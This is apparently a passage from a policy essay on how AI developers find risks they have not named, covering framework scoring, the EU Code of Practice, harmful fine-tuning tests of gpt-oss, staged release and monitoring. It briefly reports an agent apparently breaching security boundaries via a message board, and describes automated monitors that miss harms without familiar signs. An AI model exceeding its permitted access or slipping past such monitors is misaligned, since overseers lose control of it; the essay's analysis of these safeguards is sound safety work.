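Most of the policies start from two to four fixed categories of risk and describe no way of finding others. Stelling and colleagues don't think a lack of methods explains this. Researchers have published ways to attack a model without a particular harm in mind, and a company could start simply, by regularly reviewing the literature.

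The scores also partly reflect the scoring rules. Stelling and colleagues gave credit only for what a company promises in its policy, and less credit if it writes "may" instead of "will". Anthropic, for example, got no credit for the open-ended testing it had described in a 2022 research paper. A company that scored zero may therefore still be looking for risks it has not named.

A high score wouldn't show that a developer was looking effectively for unnamed risks, because Stelling and colleagues judged whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. OpenAI's 2023 policy would probably have scored higher than all twelve policies they assessed on this criterion, even though its scorecard had no test for its unknown-unknowns row. They did the work at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's policy, the third-highest scorer overall.

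California law may discourage companies from promising to look for risks they have not named. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. A company that promises an open-ended search in its framework could be fined if officials decide it searched badly, a risk it would avoid by promising only to test for three named dangers. Requiring every company to conduct an open-ended search would remove that disadvantage.

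### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to look for risks they have not named. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model.

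The Code also asks signatories to look beyond these four. They have to list the risks the model could pose to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using what they know about similar models, past incidents and near misses, and then decide which of these risks are systemic. Their testing has to include some open-ended checks for unexpected behaviour. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the systemic risks they have identified to be acceptable.

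This is much closer to OpenAI's 2023 promise than anything in the twelve policies. Its weakness is that the company itself identifies the risks. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to effects that are "reasonably foreseeable", so a company that searches honestly and adds nothing to the list has probably complied with the law.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a public summary of how the company meets the Code and California's law. OpenAI sets a much lower bar for severity there than in its own framework, counting risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. But it describes the risks as "foreseeable and material" and lists the same four as the Code. The open-ended part of the exercise seems to have added no category, unless there is one in the fuller document behind this summary.

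OpenAI's handling of incidents is probably more useful against unknown unknowns, because a journalist or a customer could report a harm that no test was designed to find. The company accepts reports from its automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, and then looks for the root cause.

OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because its tests couldn't rule this out. Applying the same standard to unnamed dangers would stop every release, because no test can rule them out.

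### Training gpt-oss to do harm

Other people can modify a model once its developer publishes the weights, so OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for testers to retrain such a model first, as an attacker might. OpenAI's researchers did this with gpt-oss before its release in August 2025.

They tried to make the model as capable as possible at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They then ran the retrained versions through OpenAI's tests for these dangers and compared the results with those of other models.

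Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both fields. It might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released, because it includes the changes an attacker would make. Tse and colleagues consider such worst-case tests necessary before any frontier model's weights are released. They also want testers to try other modifications, such as merging the model with another one or editing its weights directly. The result is still only a lower bound, since someone with better data or a later technique might get stronger capabilities from gpt-oss.

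The study gives no direct evidence about dangers outside biology and hacking, because nobody can design training for a harm they haven't imagined. For example, the researchers never tried retraining gpt-oss to manipulate electricity prices.

OpenAI's gpt-oss was not far ahead of other open-weight models, which is somewhat reassuring, if only indirectly, but OpenAI could have compared the models' general abilities without the harmful training.

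### Leaving a risk out until there is evidence

The open-weight framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in 2026 covers misuse and accidents. It leaves out loss of control and systemic risks because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these worse than offering a closed model does. They will add these risks if such evidence appears. Z.ai was one of six companies that had promised a safety framework at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and had not published one when Stelling and colleagues did their scoring, so even an incomplete framework is progress.

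The omission is narrower than it sounds, because Tse and colleagues don't dismiss the danger of losing control of an AI system, and a companion framework sets limits for it. They consider the marginal risk of openness, meaning how much it adds to that danger, and conclude that nobody has shown that it adds any.

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that methods for monitoring downloaded models are underdeveloped, so evidence of their risks is likely to arrive late, when it can affect only the next release. The Hugging Face attack already gives some reason to expect a difference between downloaded models and those a developer still controls, because OpenAI could shut its prototype down afterwards.

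Two other parts of the framework suit unknown unknowns better. Tse and colleagues would judge a release by where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once modified, and how well society could withstand and recover from the harm. The last factor matters whatever the harm turns out to be. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next because hospitals and banks had become better at recovering from attacks. But the framework gives no way to put numbers on the four factors, so two developers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

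Tse and colleagues also suggest learning from closed models. A company that hosts a model can see some of what its customers try to do with it. If those customers discover a new kind of misuse, developers of similar open models can assume that their own users will discover it too. This could turn some unknown unknowns into known risks fairly quickly, if companies share what they see with their competitors.

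The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release. In the yellow zone, it limits or staggers access, for instance by admitting vetted researchers first or by hosting the model while it decides whether to publish the weights.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets a developer learn more about a model before taking a step it can't reverse. Z.ai tried to do this when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Companies that never publish weights also stage their releases. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would open the model's most advanced hacking abilities first to a group of testers and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the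 company's framework, so in this case OpenAI had already identified the risk.

A stage reveals more unlisted dangers when more people use the model and when somebody notices more of the misuse. Suppose one conversation in a million involves a harmful use that nobody has thought of. A hundred testers who each hold a thousand conversations have about a 10 percent chance of coming across it. Ten million conversations on a public service would include about ten such uses on average, and almost certainly at least one. But if the developer's monitoring recognises only one in twenty of them, the developer has about a 39 percent chance of noticing any.

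That is still four times the testers' chance, even if the testers recognise everything they see. A developer that wants to find unlisted dangers therefore needs a stage in which a large and varied public uses the model, and should probably spend as much effort on monitoring as on recruiting testers. Giving selected security companies two weeks of access is a reasonable way to look for security flaws, but not for most other dangers.

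During a hosted stage, a developer could also let vetted researchers retrain the model on the developer's servers. This would show some of what people might later do with the weights, while the developer can still withdraw the retrained models.

### Findings that would change a release

The schemes differ in what would make a developer hold a model back and in what must happen before an unlisted danger could do so.

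| Scheme | Finding that would hold back a release | What an unlisted danger needs first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A category still rated "high" or worse with safeguards in place | The company's leaders add a category for it |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The model crosses a "High" threshold and the safeguards don't reduce the risk enough | It meets all five criteria |
| EU Code of Practice | The company judges a systemic risk unacceptable | The company identifies it as systemic |
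| gpt-oss study | The retrained model reaches "High", or goes well beyond other open models, in biology or hacking | Researchers think of it and design training for it |
| Tse and colleagues | The model crosses a red line, including after modification | Evidence appears and somebody draws a new line |
| Staged release | Serious misuse comes to light before the weights are out | Somebody notices it |

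Under all of these schemes except staged release, someone has to classify a danger before it can affect the decision, so a strange observation that fits no category can be left out. Roughly this happened at OpenAI in 2026, when staff saw an agent using the message board in May and, in June, on-call staff let the test continue after an alert.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that doesn't depend on classification. Automated monitors now check all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

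OpenAI's rule for its own training and testing doesn't require anyone to identify the danger before stopping. The monitors look for familiar signs, such as unauthorised access or stolen data, so they would miss a harm that leaves none of these. The rule doesn't cover decisions about release, but a developer could use a similar one during a staged release and keep the weights private while any serious alert from the hosted version remained unexplained. A developer can meet that condition, unlike a demand for proof that a model is safe.
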